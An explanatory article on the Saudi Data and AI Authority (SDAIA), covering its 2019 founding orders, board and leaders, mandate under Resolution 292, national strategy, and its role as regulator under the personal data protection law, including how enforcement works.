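# The Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA): founding, structure and mandate

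## The royal orders of 2019 and the first appointments

The Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA) is the Saudi government body responsible for data and artificial intelligence. King Salman created it by royal order on 30 August 2019. It is based in Riyadh and answers directly to the prime minister. Abdullah Alghamdi, a software engineer, has been its president since October 2019. SDAIA consists of three bodies: the National Information Center (NIC), a state computing centre that dates from 1979; the National Data Management Office (NDMO), which writes the rules for handling data; and the National Center for Artificial Intelligence (NCAI), for research, development and adoption.

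Most descriptions of SDAIA come from SDAIA itself or from Saudi media. The entry *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA)* (2025) in the online encyclopedia Saudipedia, for example, presents it as the sole entity responsible for national data. *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (2026), by the outside consultancy DGA Group, called it the kingdom's most important regulator for data and AI.

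### King, Cabinet and crown prince

Saudi Arabia's king appoints ministers and can create a state body with a single signed order. The prime minister heads the Cabinet (formally the Council of Ministers), which approves policies, international agreements and draft laws.

In 2019 King Salman was also prime minister, and his son, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, was deputy prime minister and minister of defence. The opening pages of SDAIA's *National Strategy for Data & AI* (2020) list both men under those titles and also name the crown prince as chairman of SDAIA. Because SDAIA answered to the prime minister, in practice it answered to the king, with his heir as chairman. The crown prince has since become prime minister. In its report on the Cabinet's decision to name 2026 the Year of Artificial Intelligence, the newspaper Okaz called him both prime minister and chairman of SDAIA, so he now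 chairs the authority and is also the official it answers to.

Royal orders and royal decrees both recur in SDAIA's history, and English-language reports often confuse them. A royal order, numbered with the prefix A, is a direct command the king uses to create bodies and appoint officials. A royal decree, numbered with the prefix M, is how the king issues a law. The General Authority for Statistics' *Statistics Law* (2025), for example, came out under Royal Decree M/29. Decrees also follow some Cabinet decisions. When the Cabinet approved an investment agreement with Iraq in December 2019, the Saudi Press Agency (2019) added that officials had prepared a royal decree. A royal order created SDAIA, although Saudipedia and many news reports call it a decree. Cabinet resolutions and orders of the prime minister have numbers without a letter prefix.

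The Saudi government launched Vision 2030 in 2016 to reduce the economy's dependence on oil. DGA Group credits the programme with turning earlier work on online government into a wider national reform agenda. In the days after the order founding SDAIA, the communications minister, Abdullah Al-Sawaha, said that the new AI centre was in line with the programme's objectives, according to Zawya's *AI center confirms Saudi Arabia's drive toward innovative future*. The order does not mention Vision 2030, and the only reason Salman gave in it was the public interest.

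### The National Information Center before 2019

One of SDAIA's three bodies was forty years old when the authority was created and had always been part of the state's security apparatus.

The government founded the National Information Center in 1979 as the Computer Center, to carry out an information system project for the Ministry of Interior. A year later it became the General Administration of Central Information, one of the ministry's most important departments, and in 1982 the Supreme Committee for Administrative Reform gave it its present name. Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia's NIC obtains star certification in cloud computing* (2019), which drew on the state news agency, gives this history, and Saudipedia's *National Information Center* (2021) has the same dates. The centre mainly served the ministry's own departments, but it also served other government agencies through branches around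 the country. Saudipedia's *Elm Company* traces the centre's commercial offshoot, the technology firm Elm, to 1988, when it began as a limited liability company under the centre to bring in foreign technology and adapt it for local use. From 2002 Elm supplied government agencies with electronic services and handled visas for the Umrah pilgrimage.

In July 2017 King Salman moved domestic intelligence and counterterrorism, along with the National Information Center, from the Interior Ministry to a new agency, the Presidency of State Security. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia forms new apparatus of state security* lists the other units that moved: the investigations directorate, the special security and emergency forces, the aviation command and the technical affairs directorate. Their staff, budgets, documents and information went with them, according to MEED's *King Salman overhauls Saudi security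 apparatus*, and the new agency reported to the prime minister, who was then the king. The grouping suggests that the government then saw the centre as part of the security apparatus.

In late May 2018 the Cabinet passed Resolution 495 on the centre. Salman cited it fifteen months later in both the order that created SDAIA and the order that appointed a new director of the centre, so it was presumably still the main text on how the centre worked. It does not seem to have changed who controlled the centre. In June 2019 Saudi Gazette still described the NIC as part of the State Security Presidency, and Eye of Riyadh's directory entry *The National Information Center (NIC)* lists it as serving State Security until 31 August 2019. A fair guess is that the resolution dealt instead with the centre's organisation and management.

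### Royal Order A/471

Salman signed the founding order, A/471, on Friday 30 August 2019, the last day of the Islamic year 1440. It was one of thirteen orders that day. Others turned the Riyadh development authority into a royal commission, created a separate ministry for industry and mining, and appointed new heads of the Royal Court, the Human Rights Commission and the National Anti-Corruption Commission. English translations of all thirteen appear in Amlak's *Royal Decrees* (2019).

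A royal order opens with a list of the texts that the king has reviewed. A/471 lists two basic laws of the state, which he cited in orders of every kind, and includes the usual catch-all for other relevant texts. Its only other entries are Royal Order A/293 of 20 July 2017, the day of the State Security reorganisation, and Cabinet Resolution 495. Both relate to the National Information Center, so in legal terms the creation of a national AI authority began as a change to the arrangements for an existing computing centre.

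Five clauses follow.

1. Salman established the authority, linked it directly to the prime minister, and gave it a board of directors under the deputy prime minister. The prime minister appoints the other board members by his own order.
2. He established two new bodies, the National Center for Artificial Intelligence and the National Data Management Office, and attached both to the authority.
3. He attached the National Information Center to the authority as well. It was to go on exercising all its existing powers, tasks and responsibilities until the legal procedures for the authority and the two new bodies were complete and they could take up their own.
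4. He gave the Cabinet's committee of experts, its legal drafting body, ninety days to prepare the detailed arrangements, "in coordination with the National Information Center".
5. He directed that the competent authorities receive the order and carry it out.

Clause three mattered most in the first months. On 30 August 2019 the authority and its two new bodies existed only in name and had no powers of their own. The NIC already had computers, staff, branches and government clients, and clause three let it keep operating under its old rules. Without that clause, there might have been a period when nobody had clear legal responsibility for systems that the police, the passport offices and others relied on every day.

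Oddly, clause four named the NIC, which was about to become a subordinate part of SDAIA, as Salman's only partner agency in drafting SDAIA's rules. The Interior Ministry and State Security, which had owned the centre, had no stated role in the drafting, and neither did the communications ministry. The ninety days ended on 28 November, and the Cabinet adopted the result, Resolution 292, about four weeks later.

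Order A/471 does not mention a president or list the data authority's functions, such as what it would regulate or build, or what information it could demand from other agencies. Other orders could be more detailed. A/472, which Salman signed the same day, specified that the new industry ministry would take over the industry and mineral resources sectors, and set when it would start work.

### The first board

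A separate order of the same date, number 74167, assigned the board's seats to offices without naming individuals. Amlak's translation and Ajel's *New Saudi center for artificial intelligence and national data management* (2019) list the same eight offices. The last column below shows which of them also received a seat that day on the board of the new Royal Commission for Riyadh City.

| Seat on SDAIA's board | Kind of office | Also on the Riyadh commission's board |
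|---|---|---|
| Minister of Interior | Security | Yes |
| National Security Adviser | Security | No |
| Head of General Intelligence | Security | No |
| Head of State Security | Security | No |
| Minister of Commerce and Investment | Economic | Yes |
| Minister of Finance | Economic | Yes |
| Minister of Communications and Information Technology | Economic | Yes |
| Minister of Economy and Planning | Economic | Yes |

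Four seats belong to security and intelligence offices and four to economic ministries, not counting the chairman, who was also minister of defence. At least the security half had worked under the crown prince before. All four security offices already had seats on the Council of Political and Security Affairs, which he chaired, as listed in Al Arabiya English's *Saudi King Salman reshapes country's political and security affairs council* (2018). Emirates 24/7 listed the ministers of commerce, finance and communications as members of the council's economic counterpart.

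The four security seats on SDAIA's board are some evidence that Salman meant it as an intelligence project, but weaker evidence than they first appear. Five of the eight offices on the board, including the Interior Ministry, also got seats on the board of a body for running Riyadh, which was created on the same day and had the same chairman. Their presence may reflect little more than habit about who belongs on a big national board. The national security adviser and the two intelligence chiefs got no seat on the Riyadh board, so they must have been included for some reason specific to data.

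The simplest explanation is that State Security and the Interior Ministry wanted a say over the NIC's new owner, and board seats were the obvious way to give them one. State Security was losing the centre that same day, and the Interior Ministry had depended on its systems for four decades. This accounts less well for the seats given to the adviser and General Intelligence, since neither had run the centre. The government may have expected the security services to help shape national policy on AI. The list of seats is consistent with either explanation, and it doesn't show how often the board met or whose views prevailed. It does show that the security offices had a formal voice in the authority from the first day, with as many seats as the economic ministries. The ministries of health, education and justice, which also hold a great deal of personal data, had no seats.

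### The appointments of August and October

The last of the thirteen orders, A/482, made Abdullah Alghamdi director of the National Information Center (NIC) at the "excellent rank", a senior civil service grade. This put him in charge of SDAIA's only working part on the day the authority was created, when it did not yet have a president. He also became responsible for the NIC's side of the drafting under clause four.

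He held the post for less than eight weeks. On 23 October 2019 Salman made him president of SDAIA with the rank of minister, in a batch of orders that also appointed new foreign and transport ministers. Saleh Al-Othaim became his deputy. The king also filled two of the three posts below them, making Esam Alwagait the new director of the NIC and Tariq bin Abdullah Al-Sheddi the first head of the NDMO. Saudi Gazette's *Faisal Bin Farhan new foreign minister; Saleh Al-Jasser minister of transport* (2019) garbled their names as "Assam Al-Waqit" and "Tareq Al-Shadai". *His Excellency Dr. Tariq bin Abdullah Al-Sheddi*, a page from the Saudi government's Institute of Public Administration, spells the second name Al-Sheddi and also dates his appointment to 23 October. Saudi Gazette reported no head for the AI centre. The Cabinet defined SDAIA's powers about two months after these appointments.

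Al-Sheddi's background is, if anything, better evidence of SDAIA's roots in the security services than the board is. He had spent most of his career in agencies that collect data before taking a job writing the rules on how the Saudi state handles it. Arab News' *Tariq Al-Sheddi, head of the National Data Management Office* (2019) reports that he worked on a technical development project for security affairs at the Interior Ministry from 1995 to 2001 and advised the director general of the Mabahith, the secret police, from 2007 to 2013. He was director general of the NIC from 2014 to 2017 and its general supervisor in 2018 and 2019. The profile also lists him as deputy for planning and development at State Security. He sat on the board of Elm and was technically qualified, with a doctorate in computing and bioinformatics from George Mason University in the United States.

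Alghamdi's background was more academic, though it also included a good deal of military work. According to Arab News' *Abdullah bin Sharaf Al-Ghamdi* (2019), he earned a degree in information systems at King Saud University in Riyadh in 1991, then a master's (1993) and a doctorate in software engineering (1997) at the University of Sheffield in England. He did postdoctoral study at the University of Ottawa in 2004. Back at King Saud University, he founded the kingdom's first software engineering department and became the first Saudi professor in the field.

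Al-Ghamdi also worked as a consultant to the British arms company BAE Systems on command, control, communications, computers and intelligence (C4I) systems, which gather information from many sources for commanders and relay their orders. Arab News says the consulting ended in 2010, while Saudipedia's *Abdullah Sharaf al-Ghamdi* (2025) places it in 2011, alongside a visiting professorship at George Mason. According to Saudipedia, in 2010 he set up a Command and Control Center for Advanced Systems, which later became Thakaa, a centre for emerging technologies including AI. He chaired a joint committee of the Defence Ministry and King Saud University on transferring command-and-control technology, and ran two international conferences on C4I. Earlier, he had developed and managed databases for the ministry and the Saudi Telecom Company.

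According to Saudipedia, he later chaired the board of a secure communications centre at the Royal Court and headed the Saudi Federation for Cybersecurity, Programming and Drones. It also credits him with leading the NIC's strategy team and the team that drafted the proposal for SDAIA. Constellation Research's *HE Prof Abdullah bin Sharaf Alghamdi* similarly lists the establishment of SDAIA among the initiatives he led. Both are admiring official biographies, so it is hard to judge how large his part was. If they are broadly right, the order of his appointments makes sense, because Salman put the man behind the proposal in charge of the NIC while its experts helped to write the rules, and then promoted him to run the authority he had proposed.

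## The mandate, the three bodies and the national strategy, 2019 to 2022

### Resolution 292

The Cabinet set out SDAIA's powers in Resolution 292, dated 24 December 2019 (27/4/1441 in the Islamic calendar). The full text is hard to find, so this section relies on documents that restate or quote it, most of them SDAIA's own.

SDAIA's *الإطار الوطني للمعايير المهنية للبيانات والذكاء الاصطناعي*, a national framework of professional standards for people who work with data and AI, opens with the usual summary of the authority's mandate. SDAIA is the kingdom's competent authority for data and AI, including big data. It is also the national reference on everything to do with regulating, developing and handling them, and it has "original competence" in operations, research and innovation in the field. The English version in Tomorrow.City's *SDAIA national reference in the field of data and AI* has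 "organization" instead of "regulation". The Arabic word, *tanzim*, covers both, but "regulation" better fits what SDAIA went on to do.

In administrative law, "original competence" is a power that a body holds in its own right rather than by delegation from another body. It does not necessarily prevent other bodies from acting in the same area. SDAIA's 2020 strategy mentions, without objection, a data analytics and AI centre at King Abdulaziz City for Science and Technology, a separate state research institution.

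The first two parts appear to be the government's usual wording for assigning a subject to an agency, since Okaz has described the National Cybersecurity Authority as the competent body and national reference in its own field. The third part matters more, because it lets SDAIA run systems as well as regulate them. SDAIA writes the rules for government data and also stores a great deal of that data. The people who draft a standard can therefore find out quickly whether a real system can meet it, but SDAIA also polices its own computing centre's compliance with the rules.

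The National Data Management Office's compliance guide, *الدليل الاسترشادي لقياس الامتثال لضوابط ومواصفات إدارة البيانات الوطنية وحوكمتها* (2023), includes clause ten of the resolution. Under the clause's first paragraph, the office sets policies, governance mechanisms and controls for data and AI, and monitors compliance once they are approved. SDAIA's board gives at least some of these approvals. For example, Okaz reported that the board had adopted general rules on reusing data for purposes other than the original one.

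The clause covers AI as well as data, which has kept the resolution relevant. *What Saudi Arabia’s AI risk management framework means for organisations*, by the law firm Gowling WLG, traces the AI risk framework that SDAIA published in April 2026 to Resolution 292, which the Cabinet had passed more than six years earlier.

### What the three bodies do

In its 2020 strategy, SDAIA described its role as setting the national agenda, coordinating it across government and overseeing its three "child entities", the NDMO, the NIC and the NCAI.

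**NDMO.** The compliance guide covers fourteen areas of data management, from data quality and storage to open data and the protection of personal data. Every government agency must set up its own data office, whose director checks the agency against a list of specifications and collects evidence. The agency gets 100% for a specification only if it has applied it in full; otherwise it gets 0%. It then sends its results to its regulator or directly to NDMO, which audits a selection of agencies. An agency that falls short must take corrective steps, report them and document them in the audit results.

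This is self-assessment with spot checks, so a lot depends on how often and how thoroughly NDMO checks. The rules also apply to private companies that handle government data on an agency's behalf, which gives the office more influence over the private sector than its name suggests.

**NIC.** Saudipedia calls the centre SDAIA's operational arm. It says the centre operates and develops platforms including Absher, for Interior Ministry services such as passports; Nafath, a single login for government services; Deem, the government cloud; the National Data Bank; and Estishraf, which analyses government data for decision-makers. An agency that uses Nafath does not have to build its own identity check. Most residents probably deal with SDAIA through these platforms without knowing it.

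SDAIA's best-known app is Tawakkalna, which Saudipedia credits to SDAIA as a whole. SDAIA launched it during the Covid-19 pandemic, along with the app Tabaud and a secure video service for government meetings. After the pandemic, Tawakkalna continued as a general app for public services. SDAIA spokesman Majid AlShehry said in The Buzz Business' *AI empowering Saudi vision* that it offered more than 315 services.

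It is harder to establish how much government data the centre holds. SDAIA wrote in its October 2020 strategy that the NIC was "hosting all government data", but this was evidently an ambition, since its own figures from that summer were lower. According to Malin, in *Saudi National Strategy for Data and AI Approved*, the data bank then held more than 80% of government datasets, or 30% of the government's total digital assets, and the cloud project was merging 83 data centres owned by over 40 state bodies. By October 2025 Saudipedia's count was 149 data centres, still with about forty agencies.

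Data quality was also a problem. AlShehry recalled that the data first arrived incomplete and in different formats, and that SDAIA spent three years standardising it. The result has some outside support. According to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia ranks among world's top 10 for private AI investment* (2026), the World Bank's *World Development Report* for 2026 presents the kingdom as a model for integrating government data.

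**NCAI.** In the strategy, SDAIA tasked the AI centre with driving the AI part of the plan, coordinating research, developing AI products and building expertise. The centre's best-known product is ALLaM, an Arabic language model. Eyenai, a device that analyses images of the retina, is a smaller example of SDAIA's AI work. AlShehry said it screens people for diabetes free of charge and refers those at risk to specialists. He credited the device to SDAIA without mentioning the centre, and gave no figures on its accuracy or the number of patients screened.

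The leadership has changed since 2019, though some reference pages are out of date. In royal orders on 15 May 2024, King Salman appointed Sami Muqeem vice-president of SDAIA, the post he had given Saleh Al-Othaim in 2019. He also made Alrebdi Alrebdi head of NDMO, where Tariq Al-Sheddi had been the first director. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia issues royal decrees* (2024) spells the new director's name Al-Rabdi. Muqeem was still vice-president in 2025, when Okaz interviewed him after the UN General Assembly in New York. Esam Alwagait, who became director of the NIC in October 2019, has served longer than either Al-Othaim or Al-Sheddi. He still held the post when he opened an AI conference in Riyadh at the end of August 2026, as reported in Asharq Al-Awsat's *SDAIA Opens DeepFest AI Event at LEAP 2026 with over 100 Speakers* (2026).

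### A chairman who is also prime minister

The founding order made the deputy prime minister chair of SDAIA's board, without naming the crown prince. When Mohammed bin Salman became prime minister in September 2022, he should have handed the chair to the next deputy prime minister under a strict reading of the order, but he kept it. Arab News' *SDAIA to continue developing human capital during 2023* (2023) gave him both titles in April of that year without mentioning the legal basis. The king may have amended the order, or the government may have treated the chair as belonging to the crown prince.

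Either way, the change removed a layer of supervision, because the chairman no longer answers to a separate prime minister. If the founding order's rule on the other seats still applies, he also appoints the rest of the board.

In the 2020 strategy, SDAIA listed its direct access to the top of the state among the kingdom's advantages, adding that "very few entities around the world have been given such an empowerment". This access does help it get things done, since few ministries would refuse a request for data from a body whose chairman also runs the government. But it also means that nobody in the executive except the king is well placed to overrule SDAIA or investigate it from outside.

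The arrangement is also typical of how the crown prince governs. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), he and his advisers worked to gain control over a sprawling bureaucracy, and the senior posts in defence and economic planning that King Salman gave him provided an early advantage. The SDAIA chair is another such post, though probably not the most important.

### The strategy of October 2020

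SDAIA spent its first year writing a national strategy. Its president, Abdullah Alghamdi, said in August 2020 that the king had approved it, and SDAIA launched it on 21 October at its first Global AI Summit in Riyadh. The strategy named five priority sectors (education, government, healthcare, energy and mobility) and grouped the work into fifteen streams, ranging from training and visas for foreign specialists to investment funds and test sites in new cities such as NEOM.

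The launch publicity set an earlier date for global leadership than the strategy did. Business Wire's *Saudi Arabia Sets out Strategy to Become a World Leader*, the official press release, said the plan would make the country a global leader in AI by 2030. In the strategy itself, SDAIA aimed to meet national priorities by 2025 and build strength in a few niches by 2030. The kingdom would become one of the leading economies using and exporting data and AI only after 2030.

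The target for AI itself has a similar problem. Saudipedia's *National Strategy for Data and AI (NSDAI)* (2025) lists ranking among the world's top fifteen countries in AI as a goal for 2030, but SDAIA's English text does not include it. The goal may come from the Arabic version or from the launch.

The other targets appear in both, and some have a recent figure that is at least relevant. The only candidate figures for investment and startups come from *SDAIA (Saudi Data and AI Authority)* on vision2030.pages.dev, an unofficial website. Their origin is unclear, and they deserve little weight.

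| Target for 2030 | Nearest recent figure | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|
| Top 15 countries in AI | Top 10 for private AI investment | World Bank, reported by Arab News in 2026 |
| 40% of the workforce with basic training in data and AI | More than a million citizens trained within a year | SDAIA's president, in Okaz in 2026 |
| About 15,000 specialists and 5,000 experts | More than 6,000 specialists trained | SDAIA's spokesman, in The Buzz Business |
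| SAR 75 billion ($20 billion) of investment | $9.1 billion | vision2030.pages.dev |
| About 300 startups | 664 companies | vision2030.pages.dev |

None of these figures measures exactly what its target does. A million citizens in one year is impressive, but the target is a share of the whole workforce, which includes millions of foreigners, and counting people who took a short course does not measure literacy. The 6,000 specialists are people SDAIA's academy has trained. They may not work in the field, and the figure leaves out specialists who trained elsewhere. The 664 companies may not all be startups. The World Bank's ranking is the best evidence of the five, because SDAIA did not produce it, but it covers only private investment and leaves out research, skills and other things a general AI ranking would include.

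SDAIA also aimed for the top ten in an "open data index", the top twenty for peer-reviewed publications on data and AI, and "high maturity" in legislation. It did not name the index or define maturity, which leaves room to choose a flattering measure later. The open data target came with a policy that is easier to check, under which agencies were to publish their data by default from 2025 unless doing so would compromise security, data protection or privacy.

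The investment target is SAR 30 billion from abroad and SAR 45 billion from within the kingdom. SDAIA counted both government and private money towards the total. This makes the target much easier to reach, since the state can meet a good part of it by spending.

### SDAIA's place in Vision 2030

SDAIA often justifies its work by its contribution to Vision 2030, but it does not run the programme. According to the Saudi Ministry of Environment, Water and Agriculture, the Cabinet gave that job to the Council of Economic and Development Affairs, a committee of ministers. The crown prince also chairs this council. Arab News reports that one office under the council reviews progress reports, looks into stalled initiatives and refers unresolved problems to a strategic committee, and that the council's own project office follows up on the council's decisions. Vision 2030 entered its last five-year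 phase in January 2026.

SDAIA often says that 66 of the programme's goals depend on data and AI. Saudipedia's *Saudi Vision 2030* lists 96 strategic objectives in total, which makes the share 69%. This must be the source of the claim, in Bawaba AI's *The chief of Sadaia reveals artificial intelligence is linked to 70*, that data and AI are linked to 70% of the programme's goals.

The meaning of the figure 66 has changed as people have repeated it. In August 2020 SDAIA expected its strategy to contribute to 66 national goals that were, in Malin's words, "directly or indirectly related to data and AI". The Buzz Business later described all 66 as "directly tied" to data and AI. Saudipedia's article on the strategy treats them as the strategy's own goals, which is almost certainly a mistake, as the strategy has only about nine headline targets.

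The original version is the one to keep, and it is a modest claim. Almost any public goal relates indirectly to data, since a government needs data to know whether it has met the goal. SDAIA also did the counting itself and had an interest in a high number. Ministries, not SDAIA, remain responsible for the 66 goals, though SDAIA supplies systems, rules and training that may help. The statistic did give SDAIA an argument for involving itself in nearly every ministry's work.

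### Where SDAIA's remit meets other agencies'

Four other bodies work in fields close to SDAIA's. The National Cybersecurity Authority is two years older than SDAIA. The king issued its founding regulation in October 2017 and amended it in September 2021, according to the authority's *تنظيم الهيئة الوطنية للأمن السيبراني*. The Digital Government Authority dates from 2021 and oversees the online services that agencies offer the public. The Ministry of Communications and Information Technology makes policy for the technology sector. The communications regulator, now called the Communications, Space and Technology Commission, supervises telecoms and cloud companies.

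Suppose a state hospital group wants to offer an app that reads patients' records and suggests which clinic they should visit. Much of the work falls to SDAIA. The group has to classify the records under NDMO's rules and justify sharing them with the app. It can use Nafath to log patients in and Deem to host the service, both supplied by the NIC. If it prefers a commercial cloud, the communications regulator sets the terms on which the cloud company operates. The Digital Government Authority reviews the app as a public service, including whether it duplicates an existing one. The cybersecurity authority sets the controls that protect the system from attack. The ministry has no obvious part in approving a single app, but it contributes earlier through industrial policy and training. According to SDAIA's strategy, it introduced machine-learning courses for schools.

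The boundaries are fairly clear when data, security and service design are separate, but they often overlap in AI systems. If someone could trick the hospital's app into revealing another patient's record, the fault would be a security weakness, a breach of personal data and a failure of the AI model all at once. SDAIA and the National Cybersecurity Authority could each fairly claim jurisdiction over it. In 2026 SDAIA published its framework for AI risks, and the National Cybersecurity Authority released its *Draft of AI Cybersecurity Guidelines*. These were part of what DGA Group called a flurry of policies and consultations from SDAIA and other technology regulators that year.

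The hospital will probably need two sets of documents on overlapping risks. Resolution 292 does little to help, because it makes SDAIA the national reference for AI, while the other authority is the national reference for cybersecurity, and an attack on an AI system belongs to both fields. If the two disagree, the prime minister, who is also SDAIA's chairman, would most likely settle the matter.

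## The personal data law and SDAIA as regulator, 2020 to 2026

Saudi Arabia had no comprehensive privacy law when the Cabinet set out SDAIA's powers in December 2019. On 1 June 2020, SDAIA's data management office, NDMO, filled part of the gap with temporary rules, the *National Data Governance Interim Regulations* (2020). NDMO based the rules on Resolution 292 and issued them "in anticipation of necessary legislation". That legislation took effect three years later, with SDAIA as the regulator.

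### The interim rules of 2020

Most of the interim rules apply only to government data. The rules on personal data apply to almost everyone.

| Subject | Main requirement | Who or what it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Agencies mark data top secret, secret, confidential or public, according to the harm a leak would do | All data held by public bodies |
| Sharing | An agency has 30 days to decide on a request for its data | Government data, except requests from state agencies for security or judicial purposes |
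| Freedom of information | Anyone may request unprotected information and appeal against a refusal | Public bodies |
| Open data | Agencies publish suitable datasets free of charge, in a form computers can read | Public bodies |
| Personal data | Organisations need the person's consent and must report leaks within 72 hours | All organisations in the kingdom, and those abroad that handle residents' data |

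Each agency classifies its own data first, because the other decisions depend on the classification. An official can release public data straight away, but must check a request for anything more sensitive against seven principles. NDMO's "open by default" approach applies only to what it termed development sectors. In the political and security sectors, data is top secret unless its nature calls for a lower level. Patients' medical files, staff phone lists and information that damages a public figure's reputation are confidential, one level above public.

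The freedom of information rules also give the public only limited access. Agencies can withhold anything that may harm the kingdom's policies or interests, and a refused applicant appeals to a board inside the same agency's data office.

The personal data rules applied widely but carried no fines. NDMO left supervision to the regulator of each industry and supervised only the organisations that had no regulator. Companies had to keep personal data inside the kingdom unless their regulator approved an exception in writing. State bodies could collect data without telling the person if they needed it for security, for the courts or to enforce another law.

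The interim personal data rules bound private shops and clinics even if they handled no government data. NDMO's longer data management standards, the basis for the agency audits described earlier, do not bind such businesses, according to *Understanding the Saudi NDMO Standards*, a guide by the software vendor Fortra.

### Why the law started late

King Salman issued the Personal Data Protection Law (PDPL) by Royal Decree M/19 on 16 September 2021, and the official gazette published it on 24 September. The law was due to take effect on 23 March 2022 but was essentially suspended, according to the lawyer Nick O'Connell in *An overview of Saudi Arabia's amended Personal Data Protection Law*. Akin Gump's *Kingdom of Saudi Arabia Approves Amendments to Personal Data Protection Law* reports that SDAIA announced it had postponed full enforcement.

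The law was probably postponed partly because the detailed regulations were not ready. The law leaves much to them, including the conditions for valid consent and the deadline for reporting a leak. DataGuidance's *Saudi Arabia* records that a draft came out for public comment on 10 March 2022, thirteen days before the law was due to start, and that its sponsors then withdrew it. Companies could hardly have prepared in that time. SDAIA's president also has to coordinate the regulations with seven other bodies, including the central bank and the foreign ministry, which probably slowed the work.

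The government also amended the law's content by Royal Decree M/148 on 27 March 2023, after SDAIA held a public consultation in late 2022. Akin Gump counts 27 amendments, while Saudi Gazette's *Personal Data Protection Law and its executive regulations come into force* (2023) counts five, perhaps because it grouped them differently.

The main changes gave more freedom to controllers, the organisations that decide why and how to use personal data. Baker McKenzie's *New amendments have been introduced to the Personal Data Protection Law* lists wider scope to collect data from third parties and reuse it, more grounds for disclosing it, and new rules on sending it abroad. Under the amended text, a company can collect or disclose personal data for its own "legitimate interests" if it respects the person's rights and the data is not sensitive, as health records are. It can also send data abroad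 for certain purposes if the destination protects the data adequately and the transfer does not harm national security. The changes look like a response to complaints from business, though the government may have wanted some of them for its own reasons.

Under the amendments, the law took effect on 14 September 2023, 720 days after its original publication in the gazette. SDAIA published the regulations only a week earlier, on 7 September. Companies then had another year to comply, until 14 September 2024, and some may have had longer, according to DLA Piper's *Data Protection in Saudi Arabia*. The 2024 deadline fell almost three years after the law first appeared in the gazette.

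The law is broad in some respects. It applies to foreign organisations that process the data of people living in the kingdom, and it covers dead people's data if that data would identify them or a relative. The digital rights group SMEX (2022) noted that other data protection laws do not extend to the dead. People can ask to see their data, get a copy, have it corrected, or have it destroyed when it is no longer needed.

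### How a case works

In a hypothetical case, a private hospital in Jeddah discovers that someone used a clerk's stolen password to copy the records of 20,000 patients.

The hospital should already be on the register of controllers that SDAIA runs through its National Data Governance Platform. Registration is free and is mandatory for organisations that handle sensitive data, which includes all health data. The hospital must also keep records of how it uses patients' data and who receives it. Only staff who need medical files for their work should have access to them. If the clerk worked in billing and could open every patient's file, the hospital was probably breaking the law before anyone stole the password.

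The hospital has 72 hours after learning of the leak to notify SDAIA. It also has to tell the patients, since the theft of their medical records could harm them. SDAIA can demand documents, and inspectors appointed by its president can examine the hospital's systems and call on the criminal police for help. The English text of the amended law, *Personal Data Protection Law* (2025), also allows SDAIA to seize the equipment used in a violation until it has decided the case.

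The case then goes to a committee of at least three people, including a technical specialist and a legal adviser. SDAIA's president forms the committee, sets its working rules and either approves its decisions or delegates the approval. According to the law firm Clyde & Co's briefing for businesses, *Enforcement of the Saudi Personal Data Protection Law is live* (2026), companies can have as little as five days to respond after SDAIA notifies them of the charges, so a hospital that only starts looking for its access logs then may not find them in time.

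The committee can issue a warning or a fine of up to SAR 5 million ($1.3 million), and up to double that for a repeat violation. It must consider how serious the violation was and how many people it affected. The hospital can appeal to a court. Unlike the cap under European Union law, this one does not rise with a company's revenue, so a big hospital group could pay the maximum fairly easily, while the same fine could ruin a small clinic.

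Anyone who illegally discloses sensitive data to harm the person concerned, or for personal gain, faces up to two years in prison, a fine of up to SAR 3 million ($800,000), or both. The Public Prosecution brings such cases before a court, and SDAIA does not decide whether someone goes to prison. A thief who sold patient records could face this penalty, but a clerk could not face it for choosing a bad password alone. Patients can complain to SDAIA and sue for compensation.

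### The enforcement record

Okaz reported that SDAIA's committees issued 48 decisions in 2025 that found violations and imposed penalties. The cases included unlawful collection and disclosure of personal data, poor security, and marketing messages sent without consent. Basmah Alsubaie, who runs a privacy consultancy, describes these in *Saudi Arabia's data protection authority steps up enforcement* as the first substantial wave of decisions under the law. Alsubaie adds that unwanted marketing is still widespread in retail, telecoms and finance.

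The committees announced more decisions in 2026, including fines and warnings. According to Okaz, the violations again included direct marketing without explicit consent. Some organisations had no proper way to answer people's requests about their data quickly, and others failed to report leaks within 72 hours. The hypothetical hospital would therefore risk a fine or warning if it did not report its leak.

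Forty-eight decisions is roughly one a week, a respectable start for the first full calendar year after the grace period. But SDAIA doesn't seem to have named the offenders or disclosed the size of the fines, so the figure is hard to interpret. All 48 could have been small penalties for text-message advertising, where the recipient has the evidence on a phone, or some could have been heavy fines on large companies.

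Under the law, a committee can order an offender to pay for a summary of the decision to be published in a local newspaper, but only after any appeal has failed or the deadline for one has passed. Some names may still come out this way. Publishing decisions regularly would help other companies more than the annual count does, since a hospital learns little from being told that an unnamed organisation had inadequate security.

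### From SDAIA to NDMO

SDAIA may not remain the regulator of the personal data law. Baker McKenzie's *Regulators, Enforcement Priorities and Penalties*, last reviewed in December 2024, says that SDAIA was to enforce the law for the first two years after it took effect. Enforcement could then pass to NDMO, depending on the law's impact and the maturity of the Saudi data sector.

By this count the two years ended in September 2025. Saleh, Ahmad and colleagues (*Data Protection and Privacy 2025*, 2025) instead count them from the law's promulgation and describe them as a minimum. That would end the period in September 2023, just as the law took effect, so Baker McKenzie's count is more plausible. Under either count, SDAIA could stay on as regulator after the two years.

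The transfer does not appear to have happened. SDAIA's committees were still announcing penalties in 2026, and SDAIA ran the consultation on changes to the regulations that October. NDMO already does some of the practical work. Al Riyadh Daily's *SDAIA Continues National Awareness Efforts on Personal Data Protection Law* reports that SDAIA ran workshops on the law through the office, including eight in the second half of 2025 for staff from 267 government bodies.

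A formal transfer to NDMO should need only a new Cabinet resolution, because the law leaves the choice of regulator to the Cabinet. The transfer would have a limited effect, since NDMO is part of SDAIA. At best, the head of NDMO would form the committees and approve their decisions in place of SDAIA's president. This would make the regulator slightly more separate from the National Information Center, but both would still answer to the same president and board.

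### A regulator that also runs databases

SDAIA enforces the privacy law while running some of the state's largest stores of personal data, which is the obvious objection to its role. The makeup of its board adds to the concern, since four of the original eight seats went to security and intelligence offices.

None of this matters much for the Jeddah hospital. SDAIA has no clear reason to protect a private hospital, and its experience of running large systems may even help it investigate the leak. But if the leak came from Tawakkalna, SDAIA's own app, SDAIA would have to notify itself. Its president would appoint the inspectors, choose the committee and approve the committee's decision about the organisation he runs.

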